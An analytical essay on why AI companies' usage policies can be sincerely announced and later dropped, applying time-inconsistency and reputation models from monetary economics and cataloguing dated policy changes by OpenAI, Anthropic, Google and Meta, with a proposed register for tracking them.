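# Making AI companies' usage policies credible against later reversal

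## Why a usage policy can be announced sincerely and dropped later

Companies that sell access to AI models publish usage policies, which many call "acceptable use policies", setting out what customers and users may not do with the models. A typical policy forbids using the model to design weapons, track someone without consent or deceive voters. The company writes and enforces the policy, and can change it even after other people have made plans based on it. Google and OpenAI, for instance, have each withdrawn a published restriction on military uses of their AI.

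A company that drops a promise may never have meant it, but economists showed in the 1970s that even a sincere, well-informed promise can be one its maker will later want to break. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises when making a promise is best for the maker at the outset but breaking it is best once others have relied on it. A promise is credible to the degree that others have good reason to expect the maker to keep it, and a time-inconsistent promise lacks this credibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses a looser test, under which a commitment is credible when other actors believe the maker will follow through. That belief can be mistaken, though, and people who trust a ban without good reason are in a bad position when the company drops it.

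### What a usage policy is, and what it is not

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited disinformation, but only seven named weapons and seven named surveillance. Developers make the rules legally binding by writing them into their terms of service or the model's licence, and users who break them can lose their accounts.

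However, the policy places obligations on the user and very few on the company. Klyman notes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as of November 2025. All six providers reserved the right to change their terms at any time, with 30 days for the consumer to accept or leave.

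A safety framework is a separate document in which a company publishes its rules for testing for and responding to catastrophic risks from its own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published one. A usage policy prohibits customers from building a biological weapon with the model, while a safety framework commits the company to certain precautions if its tests show that the model could help a novice build one. This difference matters for credibility because a safety framework directly restrains the company's own research and sales, whereas a usage policy costs the company money only when it turns a customer away.

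Anthropic's standard contract for individuals, its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), incorporates its usage policy, but a large customer can negotiate a contract that departs from the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves the company's right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers where it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allows case-by-case exceptions for partners the company approves. A published ban can therefore stay unchanged while a contract that few people have seen permits some of what it forbids. Government customers may ask for an all-lawful-purposes clause, which lets them use a model for anything the law allows and so removes, for them, any restriction that goes beyond the law.

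Last, engineers can build limits into the model itself or the servers that run it, by training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. These limits do not match the written rules exactly. Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI treats contractual restrictions, specifications of model behaviour and oversight of the customer as separate safeguards that it can combine as each case requires. A company can delete a rule from its web page in a minute, but the model will go on refusing until engineers change it too. A policy can also contain a ban that no software enforces.

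### Who relies on the policy

Business customers read these documents before they buy. Anthropic offers them to customers' security, legal and procurement teams, and emails customers when the usage policy changes. A hospital group or newspaper that builds a product on a model may then give its patients or readers assurances that depend on the supplier's rules, and it would have to rebuild the product to switch suppliers later.

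Staff also rely on the policy, though less visibly. An engineer who would not work on weapons can take a job at a company whose policy bans weapons uses, turn down a better-paid one elsewhere, and spend years on the company's models. Investors can have similar scruples. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI firms cite the ethical concerns of employees or financial backers as a reason not to compete for US military contracts. It adds that research on how much this matters consists almost entirely of anecdotal case studies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

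Governments rely on company promises when deciding what to legislate. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 leading AI companies in 2023. One, as Klyman describes it, was to publicly report a model's appropriate and inappropriate uses. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable use policies. Neither the commitment nor the Act requires a company to enforce its policy or ban any particular use. Safety frameworks have had more influence. They served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Legislatures may also feel less need to ban a use that companies already forbid.

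Rivals watch the policy to decide whether they can risk a similar restraint or should pursue the customers the ban turns away. The public uses it to decide how far to trust the company and how hard to press politicians for regulation. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators can each interpret the same statement differently. Rosenstock also argues that a declaration of ethical intent signals that intent only if companies that make such declarations behave differently from companies that don't.

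### The best plan today and the best action tomorrow

A teacher announces a final exam so that the students will study, and sincerely intends to hold it. By the morning of the exam, the students have already learned the material. Holding the exam would mean a miserable morning for them and a weekend of marking for the teacher, so cancelling it now looks best for everyone. But next year's students will hear about the cancellation, and they won't study.

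The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott turned this pattern into a general argument about government in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their best-known application is inflation, but their simplest is a flood plain. They suppose that society is better off with no houses on the plain, but that once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no flood protection. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and army engineers then put up the levees. The government made the best decision available at the time, but the result is worse than if the law had prohibited the houses.

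A government's plan influences people before it is carried out, because they act on what they expect the government to do. When the time comes to carry it out, they have already acted. A planner who then asks what is best from that point on has no reason to count this past influence, and so picks a different action, even if the plan was sincere. Kydland and Prescott show that this problem, called time inconsistency, is absent only when people's earlier choices did not depend on the expected policy or when those choices made no difference to the planner's goal. A company that drops a usage rule nobody ever acted on is therefore not being time-inconsistent, though the decision may be open to other objections.

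The argument was surprising because little has to go wrong for the problem to arise. In Kydland and Prescott's paper, everybody agrees on the goal, and the planner knows the size and timing of every effect and gives full weight to the future. They write that the reason policymakers should follow rules is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem appears even in a society of households with identical tastes, where there is no conflict of interest to cause it. People also need only a rough idea of how the government will respond to events for the problem to arise.

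The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a summary for the public of the two economists' prize-winning work, describes a government that promises a tax cut for investment. Once firms have built factories that they cannot move, the government can withdraw the cut and collect the revenue.

An AI company can find itself in the same position as the government. In its first year, the company sincerely bans all military use of its models. No defence ministry is asking for them, so the ban loses it no sales, and it attracts researchers who would have gone elsewhere, cautious customers and some goodwill in the press. Three years later, a ministry offers a large contract with an all-lawful-purposes clause. By then the researchers have moved city and hold shares they cannot yet sell, and the customers have built their products. The company has already gained most of what the ban could bring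 from these people, and it would keep much of that even if it dropped the ban, while the contract would bring in new money. The temptation is what the company would gain at that moment by breaking its promise.

A company tempted to drop a usage policy also faces later losses, such as resignations, wary recruits, and customers who leave when their contracts run out. How much these losses matter to the company depends partly on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's benefits count today. At 0.9, a loss of $100 next year counts as $90 now. A company that is short of cash, or in a race it expects to end soon, will behave as if its discount factor were low. The people deciding may also have changed. A new chief executive had no part in the promise but still inherits the staff whom the ban attracted.

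The comparison with government is inexact because Kydland and Prescott's planner wants what the public wants, while a company has shareholders, whose interests can differ from those of users or of people a weapon is used against. Some reversals are therefore simple conflicts of interest, which can be explained without time inconsistency. But time inconsistency is still a problem alongside these conflicts, because the company itself loses when people expect a reversal. For example, applicants who expect the company to drop the ban for a big enough contract will not accept lower pay because of it. The company would gain more from the same promise if it could bind itself to keep it.

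*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that even a company that intends to put safety first cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement. That is probably too strong, since a company that breaks its promise could also lose next year's recruits, a penalty that no regulator has to impose. Whether that penalty is big enough depends on how the loss compares with what the company would gain by breaking the promise.

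### Time inconsistency, competition and learning

A reversal is a change that removes or weakens a restriction others relied on. Time inconsistency is only one possible cause, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

Competition works differently, because it can push a company to drop a policy even if nobody has relied on it. Suppose several companies would all prefer that nobody sell AI for mass surveillance, but each expects a rival to take any sale it refuses. Each then has a reason to sell, even a new company that has never promised anything. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on an economic model with this structure, in which adding firms makes a development race riskier even though individual firms might prefer a slower and safer one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to voluntary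 commitments, which tend to erode because safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development under certain conditions, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The remedy has to cover the rivals too, through law or an agreement among companies, because making one company's promise harder to break would only make that company lose the sale.

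A company may also drop a policy because it has learned something. Kydland and Prescott assumed a planner who already knows everything relevant, but nobody writing rules for AI does. Until 2025 Anthropic banned all lobbying and campaign content. It then narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting because, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had reported that the ban also blocked policy research and civic education. If that account is right, the change was a correction, and a commitment device that prevented it would have done harm. The Carnegie Endowment's primer on safety frameworks warns that many of the tests and precautions companies favour could look ill-conceived after a year or two of experience. Companies therefore need a procedure for revising rules on the basis of published evidence.

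Hypothetical cases help to tell the causes apart. Competition is the cause if the company would keep the ban were every rival required to observe it. If the company, knowing what it knows now, would not have written the ban at the start, before anybody had relied on it, the cause is something it has learned since. If it would write the same ban again tomorrow to attract new recruits, while breaking it for the old ones, the cause is almost purely time inconsistency.

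Real cases will involve more than one of these causes. The company with the ministry's offer can say truthfully that a rival would sign, and that its blanket ban also rules out harmless work such as scheduling repairs for ambulances. Whatever the true cause, a company has reason to say it changed its policy because it learned something, since that is the most respectable explanation. OpenAI heads a paragraph of its policy "We update as we learn", and Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". Both phrases fit an honest correction and an opportunistic reversal equally well. Outsiders need to see the evidence behind a change, and its timing relative to any contract, to judge which one it is.

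### Credible without being permanent

A usage policy can sensibly allow for change and still be credible, because its credibility depends on what the company actually promised. Few people should believe "We will never sell to a military." They have better grounds for believing a more modest promise, such as "We will not sell to a military before 2029, and we will give a year's notice of any change after that," and an engineer can plan around it.

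Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make changing the rules slow and difficult except in emergencies. For example, they proposed that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The delay gives people time to adjust before a new rule applies, so the policymaker is less tempted to exploit their reliance on the old one. The 30 days' notice that consumers of AI services get may be enough for someone with a monthly subscription, but it is little help to a hospital with a product in use or a researcher with unvested shares.

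A company can also leave room for change by writing in an escape clause, a term that says when the rule may be set aside. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests one for safety frameworks, under which a company may stop following its commitments if a competitor that ignores them is close to building more capable models. Anyone who relies on such a promise knows the exception in advance, provided the company cannot simply declare that the condition holds. A company can also delegate the decision to a body with its own mandate, so that the company cannot easily take it back. According to the Nobel Prize summary, economists turned toward delegation after 1977 because binding rules left governments too little flexibility when shocks came. Several countries gave control of interest rates to independent central banks instead.

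All of this depends on people noticing when the text changes. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every difference between two versions of a document, makes changes easy to see. Anthropic posts redlines beside several versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Silent changes are hard to notice because the company materially changes a commitment without identifying the change in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (2026) found such changes in every category of safety-framework commitment it measured.

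Readers can also mistake a policy for a firmer promise than it is. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an insider, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its safety framework, and had specifically warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

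## Building the record of what was promised and what changed

To judge whether a company has gone back on a promise, an outsider needs both the old text and the new one, but companies usually display only the new one. The remedy is a register of changes, a table with one row for each rule the company has altered. A customer's lawyer or a worried employee can start one in an afternoon, and a company that wants people to believe its promises can publish its own.

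### What goes into a row

OpenAI's deletion of its military ban makes a good first entry in the register because journalists caught it within days. Until 10 January 2024, the company's policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* quoted both versions. A register should do the same, because a paraphrase such as "softened its military ban" contains a judgement that the reader can't check. The exact words also show that, on a plain reading, the new rule no longer prohibits an army clerk from using ChatGPT to process fuel orders.

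The next entries in the record are the date the company published the new text and the date that text took effect. The gap between them shows how much notice the company gave. In this case there was no gap, and OpenAI did not announce the deletion.

The record should quote the company's reason for a change and note where the company gave it, since it may give more than one. OpenAI said in its changelog, a dated list of short descriptions of each revision, that the January 2024 rewrite made its policies "clearer". A spokesperson told The Intercept much the same. In a second email, the spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". The second reason is far more informative, but it is not in the changelog.

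Direction means whether the new wording is tighter, looser or the same. It has to be judged separately for each use, because a single rating for the whole document would hide differences between uses. OpenAI's rewrite was looser for military work in general but about the same for weapons, and the spokesperson confirmed that militaries still could not use the service to develop them.

The keeper should search a fixed period before each change, say six months, for the same kinds of event, such as contracts, elections, new laws, incidents and moves by rivals. Otherwise a critic who already suspects a motive will always find something to support it. It also helps to note who had relied on the old rule, because loosening a rule is a reversal only if someone relied on it. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and went on to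 lead its geopolitics team, recalls that the company completely prohibited military use at the time. The row should include anyone who took a job there on that understanding.

### Finding the old text

Some companies keep archives of their usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI each link from their current policy to the previous one. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy: one that took effect in September 2023, two in June 2024, one in September 2025 and one in November 2026. These archives are convenient, but the companies whose conduct is in question control them.

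The usual independent check is the Wayback Machine, a service of the nonprofit Internet Archive that saves dated copies of public web pages. These copies narrow down when a policy changed but may not show the exact date. If the last copy with the old wording is from a Monday and the first with the new wording is from that Thursday, the company made the change between those two copies. Site owners can ask the Archive to exclude their pages, so whoever keeps the record should save copies too.

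Independent trackers do some of this work continuously. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, publicly tracks changes to AI companies' policies, especially those the companies don't announce. ConductAtlas (2026) is a commercial equivalent. Its record of Anthropic's policy, captured on 6 March 2026, includes the time of capture to the minute, a Wayback Machine link and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the file. Altering a single comma in the file would change the hash, so anyone can check later that the stored copy is intact.

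Trackers make mistakes, though. On 27 February 2026 ConductAtlas logged a change to Anthropic's usage policy as "negative" for users. But the entry described the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rijo's list has no new Anthropic policy that month. A tracker's alert is a reason to compare the two policy texts, and the register entry should be based on that comparison.

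The keeper also has to save the pages that a policy links to. OpenAI's policy bans "political campaigning" and links the phrase to a help page, where OpenAI explains that users may brainstorm slogans or draft a speech for a person to deliver, but may not produce campaign messages at scale or automate outreach to voters. The company could change what the ban covers by editing only the help page.

### Seven changes from 2024 to 2026

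| Company and date | Change | Notice | Company's reason | Direction | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | Deletes ban on "military and warfare", keeps ban on weapons | None | Clearer, more readable rules | Looser | Plans for cybersecurity tools with DARPA |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Permits itself to tailor the rules by contract for some government customers | Not established | Beneficial uses by selected agencies | Looser for those customers | New general policy takes effect on 6 June |
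| Meta, 4 November 2024 | Keeps Llama's written military ban, exempts US defence agencies and contractors | None | US security and technological lead | Looser for those customers | Report that researchers tied to China's military had adapted Llama |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | Deletes its list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons | None | Global competition, in which democracies should lead | Looser | New US president revokes his predecessor's order on AI |
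| OpenAI, 29 October 2025 | Drops rule against building sexually explicit tools | None | One set of rules for all products | Looser on this point | Chief executive promises erotica for verified adults |
| Anthropic, 8 October 2026 | Lifts ban on personalised campaign targeting, extends rules on weapons, surveillance and machines | 35 days | Mostly clarifies existing rules | Mixed | Company's September report on misuse of Claude |
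| OpenAI, 21 October 2026 | Requires approval for police uses, creates exceptions for approved partners | 30 days | Clarifies rules, includes existing principles | Mixed | Discount deal for US governments |

Google's entry has the longest history. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google described its software as "non-offensive", a phrase that Shoker treats as a public relations device. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The list was a pledge about what Google itself would build, but employees and the public could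 rely on it as they would on a usage policy.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika argued that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018, that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That is a real commitment, but Google no longer rules out any particular product. It defends the change by appealing to what it has learned and to competition, but neither argument addresses the employees who had stayed because of the list.

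Comparing only the text of Meta's policy would not reveal what changed in November 2024. The acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military use both before and after that date. But that month Meta announced it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It argued that American open models would serve US security and help set the global standard. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model, a use Meta called unauthorised. Since Meta cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, the ban mostly held back organisations that cared about complying with it, notably American contractors.

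Anthropic acted more openly by writing the power to make exceptions into its policy. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to expose human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. It kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations for those agencies. A register can record this power and the date it appeared, but it can show how Anthropic has used the power since only where the company or its customer discloses a contract.

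### OpenAI's clarifications

OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries going back to February 2021, and in some of them the company states changes plainly. In the November 2022 entry, for example, it wrote that developers no longer had to register their applications and that it would monitor for violations instead. In more recent entries, it describes changes as clarifications. It made its rules "clearer" in January 2024, set out to "clarify" prohibitions in January 2025, and "clarified" several more in October 2026.

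The exception is October 2025, when OpenAI's stated aim was to have one set of policies for all products. The previous version had told developers not to build tools with sexually explicit or suggestive content. The new text, which the legal news site Practice Source reproduced in full, prohibits sexual content only if it involves sexual violence, non-consensual intimate material or minors. Two weeks earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. OpenAI repeatedly delayed the feature and then left it without a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and in September 2026 ChatGPT was still restricting such requests. OpenAI therefore loosened its written rule without much changing the product. Anthropic's policy still bans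 "erotic chats".

OpenAI published the 2026 revision on 21 October, and it took effect on 20 November. Its most discussed part requires approval for services that pass users directly through to OpenAI's models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that the company justified this as a way to keep safeguards consistent. The revision also tightens the 2025 policy by extending the requirement for OpenAI's approval from national security and intelligence uses to law enforcement. But it adds a section that allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, so a police force with approval may be able to do things that the 2025 policy prohibited for everyone.

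A smaller change shows why the comparison has to go line by line. The 2025 rule covered any "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. The 2026 rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, and it adds a ban on implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The rule now clearly doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease. The changelog's closest reference to this is a phrase about "requirements for high-stakes uses", so whether the change counts as silent depends on how generously one reads that phrase.

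Six weeks before the revision, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced free licences and half-price usage for US federal agencies, with the same offer to state, local and tribal governments, many of which run police forces. OpenAI may have written the approval rule to accommodate these new customers or to restrict what they could do, and the dates fit both explanations.

### Anthropic's October 2026 policy, clause by clause

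Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revision as clarification of existing rules, with new examples to reflect the longer and more independent work Claude now does. The clauses moved in different directions, which is easiest to see one clause at a time.

Over three versions of its usage policy, Anthropic went from forbidding election campaign work to permitting most of it, though each change looks modest next to the version before. In *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before the presidential election, Anthropic told voters and campaigns that it banned political campaigning and lobbying altogether. An archived Anthropic policy forbade promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position". The 2025 policy narrowed the ban but still prohibited voter targeting. Rijo compared the texts and found that the ban on "personalized vote or campaign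 targeting based on individual profiles or data" has now been removed too.

Other parts of the policy still limit some targeting. They prohibit deceiving voters, making mass automated calls that hide their artificial origin, and tracking a person's online activities or associations without consent. A campaign can apparently sort registered voters by age and district and write a different letter to each group, but it probably breaks the tracking rule if it monitors what named voters post online. Competition does not obviously explain the change, because OpenAI still bans automated outreach to voters.

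Anthropic's timing counts in its favour. It published the policy on 8 October, but the new text took effect on 12 November, nine days after the US midterms, so no midterm campaign could use the looser rules.

The rules on weapons became tighter. The policy now names software and components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, and it bans mounting weapons on drones or other vehicles. The company had found several attempts to develop guidance or control software for weapons with Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge. A company that says it has learned something should supply this sort of evidence. But the clause on government contracts also applies to the weapons rules, so the tighter rules bind hobbyists more firmly than defence ministries.

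The surveillance section now covers tracking people through previously collected data as well as tracking them live. It also forbids using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge, or to improve tools meant for prohibited surveillance. It allows journalism, legal research by police and courts, and checks that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on their own bank accounts.

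The rules on physical actions address a newer use of Claude, controlling hardware that can hurt someone. If the machine acts without a human approving each step, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time, and it must stop or hold a safe state when the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the machine or a separate controller, so a faulty output from the model can't override them. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

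Other clauses are harder to label. News organisations and other publishers benefit because automatically generated content for publication no longer counts as a high-risk use that needs human review and disclosure. A new section on deceptive campaigns gathers rules previously scattered through the document and adds a ban on planting misleading websites to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems. Rijo also noticed that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and may now act if it only suspects one, although it has added a warning as a milder response. This is a tightening for people who want the rules enforced, but a business that depends on Claude may see it mainly as more discretion for Anthropic.

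Adding these changes up to call the policy tighter on balance would be a mistake, because a safer robot arm does not help a voter who objects to profiling. Outsiders also can't easily test the claim that most of the changes are clarifications, because only Anthropic knows what it was enforcing before. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that when a company builds on Claude, a client or the legal department can hold its product team to a rule once the rule is explicit. Written clarifications therefore give people more to rely on, even if enforcement stays the same.

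### Keeping a promise without rewriting it

A company can break a promise without changing its wording. The best evidence of this comes from the 2023 White House commitments, which the companies never formally rewrote. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original document, and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined only in 2024. A company got a 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required, and a 0 otherwise.

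Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Anyone coding the direction of policy changes should expect similar disagreement and use a second reader.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. The paper's abstract gives the average for it as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the scores because, of the five companies that scored above zero, three met two of the three indicators and the other two can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

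High scores also need careful reading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Every company except Apple publicly reported which uses are inappropriate, the indicator closest to a usage policy. That indicator tests only whether a company published its rules, so a company that never enforced them would get the same mark.

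A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security practices secret. But the scoring was also lenient, because a company got credit for a constructive step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. The study measures how much of a promise outsiders can confirm, which was about half for these companies. A register that tracked only the wording of promises would have no entries for the same period.

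### What the wording leaves out

A register built from news reports will reflect what journalists choose to cover. They probably cover loosenings more than tightenings, since a broken promise makes a better story, but nobody seems to have measured this and there are clear exceptions. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported on a tightening, OpenAI's decision to give under-18s less practical information about weapons. With Anthropic's October policy, the general press led with the ban on cruelty toward AI models. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, added that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, a description that leaves out both the end of the targeting ban and the November start date. A trade publication for marketers covered the end of that ban prominently. Whoever keeps the register can avoid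 most of this problem by checking the policy pages on a fixed schedule, regardless of the news.

Enforcement is harder to observe. While OpenAI still banned military use, it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. The site's review of customised chatbots suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. If so, OpenAI's removal of the ban in January 2024 changed less in practice than the new wording implies.

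Companies can publish tests of whether their models follow the written rules. Anthropic wrote 600 prompts about elections, half harmful and half legitimate, and checked whether Claude refused the harmful ones and helped with the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. These are good results, but Anthropic chose the prompts itself. The test also covers only how the models respond to requests, not how often Anthropic closes the accounts of people who break the rules or what it permits under a government contract.

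Even a rule that a company enforces faithfully can be unclear about what it forbids. In February 2026 OpenAI told Bloomberg that the use of its open models in a Pentagon trial of drone swarms would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker points out that the assurance depends on whether a tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands for armed drones counts as helping to build a weapon. The policy can be read either way. Shoker, who used to give feedback on such policies at OpenAI, thinks AI companies keep them vague so their leaders can preserve "optionality".

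## Weighing the gain from reversal against the loss of trust

A register of past changes shows which promises a company has dropped. Whether it will keep the others depends on what it would gain by breaking them and what it would lose afterwards. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) compares the two for a government that promises low inflation. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and much of it applies to a usage policy.

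### Why a modest promise can hold where a perfect one fails

The government in the model chooses the inflation rate in each period and tries to keep a cost, z, as low as possible:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The term (a/2)π² is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The term b(π − πᵉ) is the benefit of surprise inflation, which can raise employment for a while and reduces the real value of government debt. The constants a and b weight the harm and the benefit. US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so Barro and Gordon put the saving from each percentage point of surprise inflation at about $10 billion.

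A government that cannot bind itself chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Slightly higher inflation adds harm at a rate of aπ and benefit at a rate of b, so the government raises inflation until the two rates are equal, at π = b/a. People can do this calculation too, so if b/a is 10%, they expect 10% inflation. The government then gets no benefit from surprise, and the country ends up with 10% inflation and a harm of b²/(2a).

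If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be zero. But once people expect zero, the government can lower its cost to −b²/2a by surprising them with 10% inflation. Its temptation to break the promise is the difference, b²/2a.

The possible loss of trust works against this temptation. In the model, people who have seen the government break its word expect 10% inflation in the next period, then trust it again. A government that breaks its promise therefore loses b²/2a one period later, which is equivalent to losing q·b²/2a today, where q is the discount factor. Barro and Gordon call this penalty the enforcement. People have reason to believe a promise only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. For a promise of zero inflation, the temptation is b²/2a and the enforcement is q·b²/2a, so the promise fails whenever q is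 below 1.

Now let the government promise some rate π between zero and b/a. The temptation becomes (a/2)(b/a − π)² and the enforcement becomes q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]. Setting them equal and dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), so the lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With b/a at 10%, a patient government (q = 0.9) can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.5%, while an impatient one (q = 0.5) can go no lower than 3.3%.

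A slightly less ambitious promise helps so much because the temptation to break it falls quickly at first, while the penalty for breaking it hardly changes. At q = 0.9, promising 0.5% inflation instead of zero cuts the temptation by about 10% and the penalty by only 0.3%. The government also keeps nearly all the benefit of being trusted, since its cost at 0.5% inflation is about 0.3% of what it would be with no credible promise.

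A company that bans all military work may be in the same position as the government that promises zero inflation. It might do better to ban only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, if that lets it accept most of the contracts it expects and still attract most of the staff it wants. But the trade-off may be less favourable than it is for inflation. An engineer who objects to all military work gets little from a narrower ban, so the company could lose much of the value of its promise as soon as it allows any military work.

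The model also gives a reason to expect broken promises in emergencies. In a war, the government needs money urgently, which raises b, and cares less about later years, which lowers q. Both changes raise the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise. Barro and Gordon therefore considered a rule that varies with circumstances. In quiet times, the government keeps inflation below what people expect, even at the risk of a recession. In return, it can exceed their expectations in an emergency without losing their trust. An escape clause in a usage policy involves a similar bargain.

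### The same calculation for a company

For a company, let G be what it would gain today by breaking a promise and V the yearly value of being trusted. If 1,000 researchers each accept $30,000 a year less because the company refuses weapons work, V is $30 million. Let p be the chance that outsiders notice the reversal, and δ the company's discount factor. If trust never returns, the company loses V next year, which counts as δV today, then δ²V for the year after, and so on. These losses add up to Vδ/(1 − δ), so the company has reason to keep its promise if

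G ≤ p·V·δ/(1 − δ)

This formula makes the loss of trust permanent, whereas in Barro and Gordon's example it lasts one period. Barro (1986) showed in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* that with permanent distrust and no end date, even a promise of zero inflation holds if the discount factor is above one half.

If V = $30 million, δ = 0.9 and p = 1, the trust at stake is worth $270 million today, so a company that would gain $200 million from a forbidden contract should turn it down. These figures are invented, but varying them shows which assumptions matter most.

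| Assumption | Expected loss from breaking the promise | Enough against a $200m gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $270m | Yes |
| Outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing | $135m | No |
| Each year, a 30% chance that trust stops paying | $51m | No |
| Both of these together | $26m | No |
| Trust returns after one year | $27m | No |
| Trust returns after 13 years | $201m | Only just |

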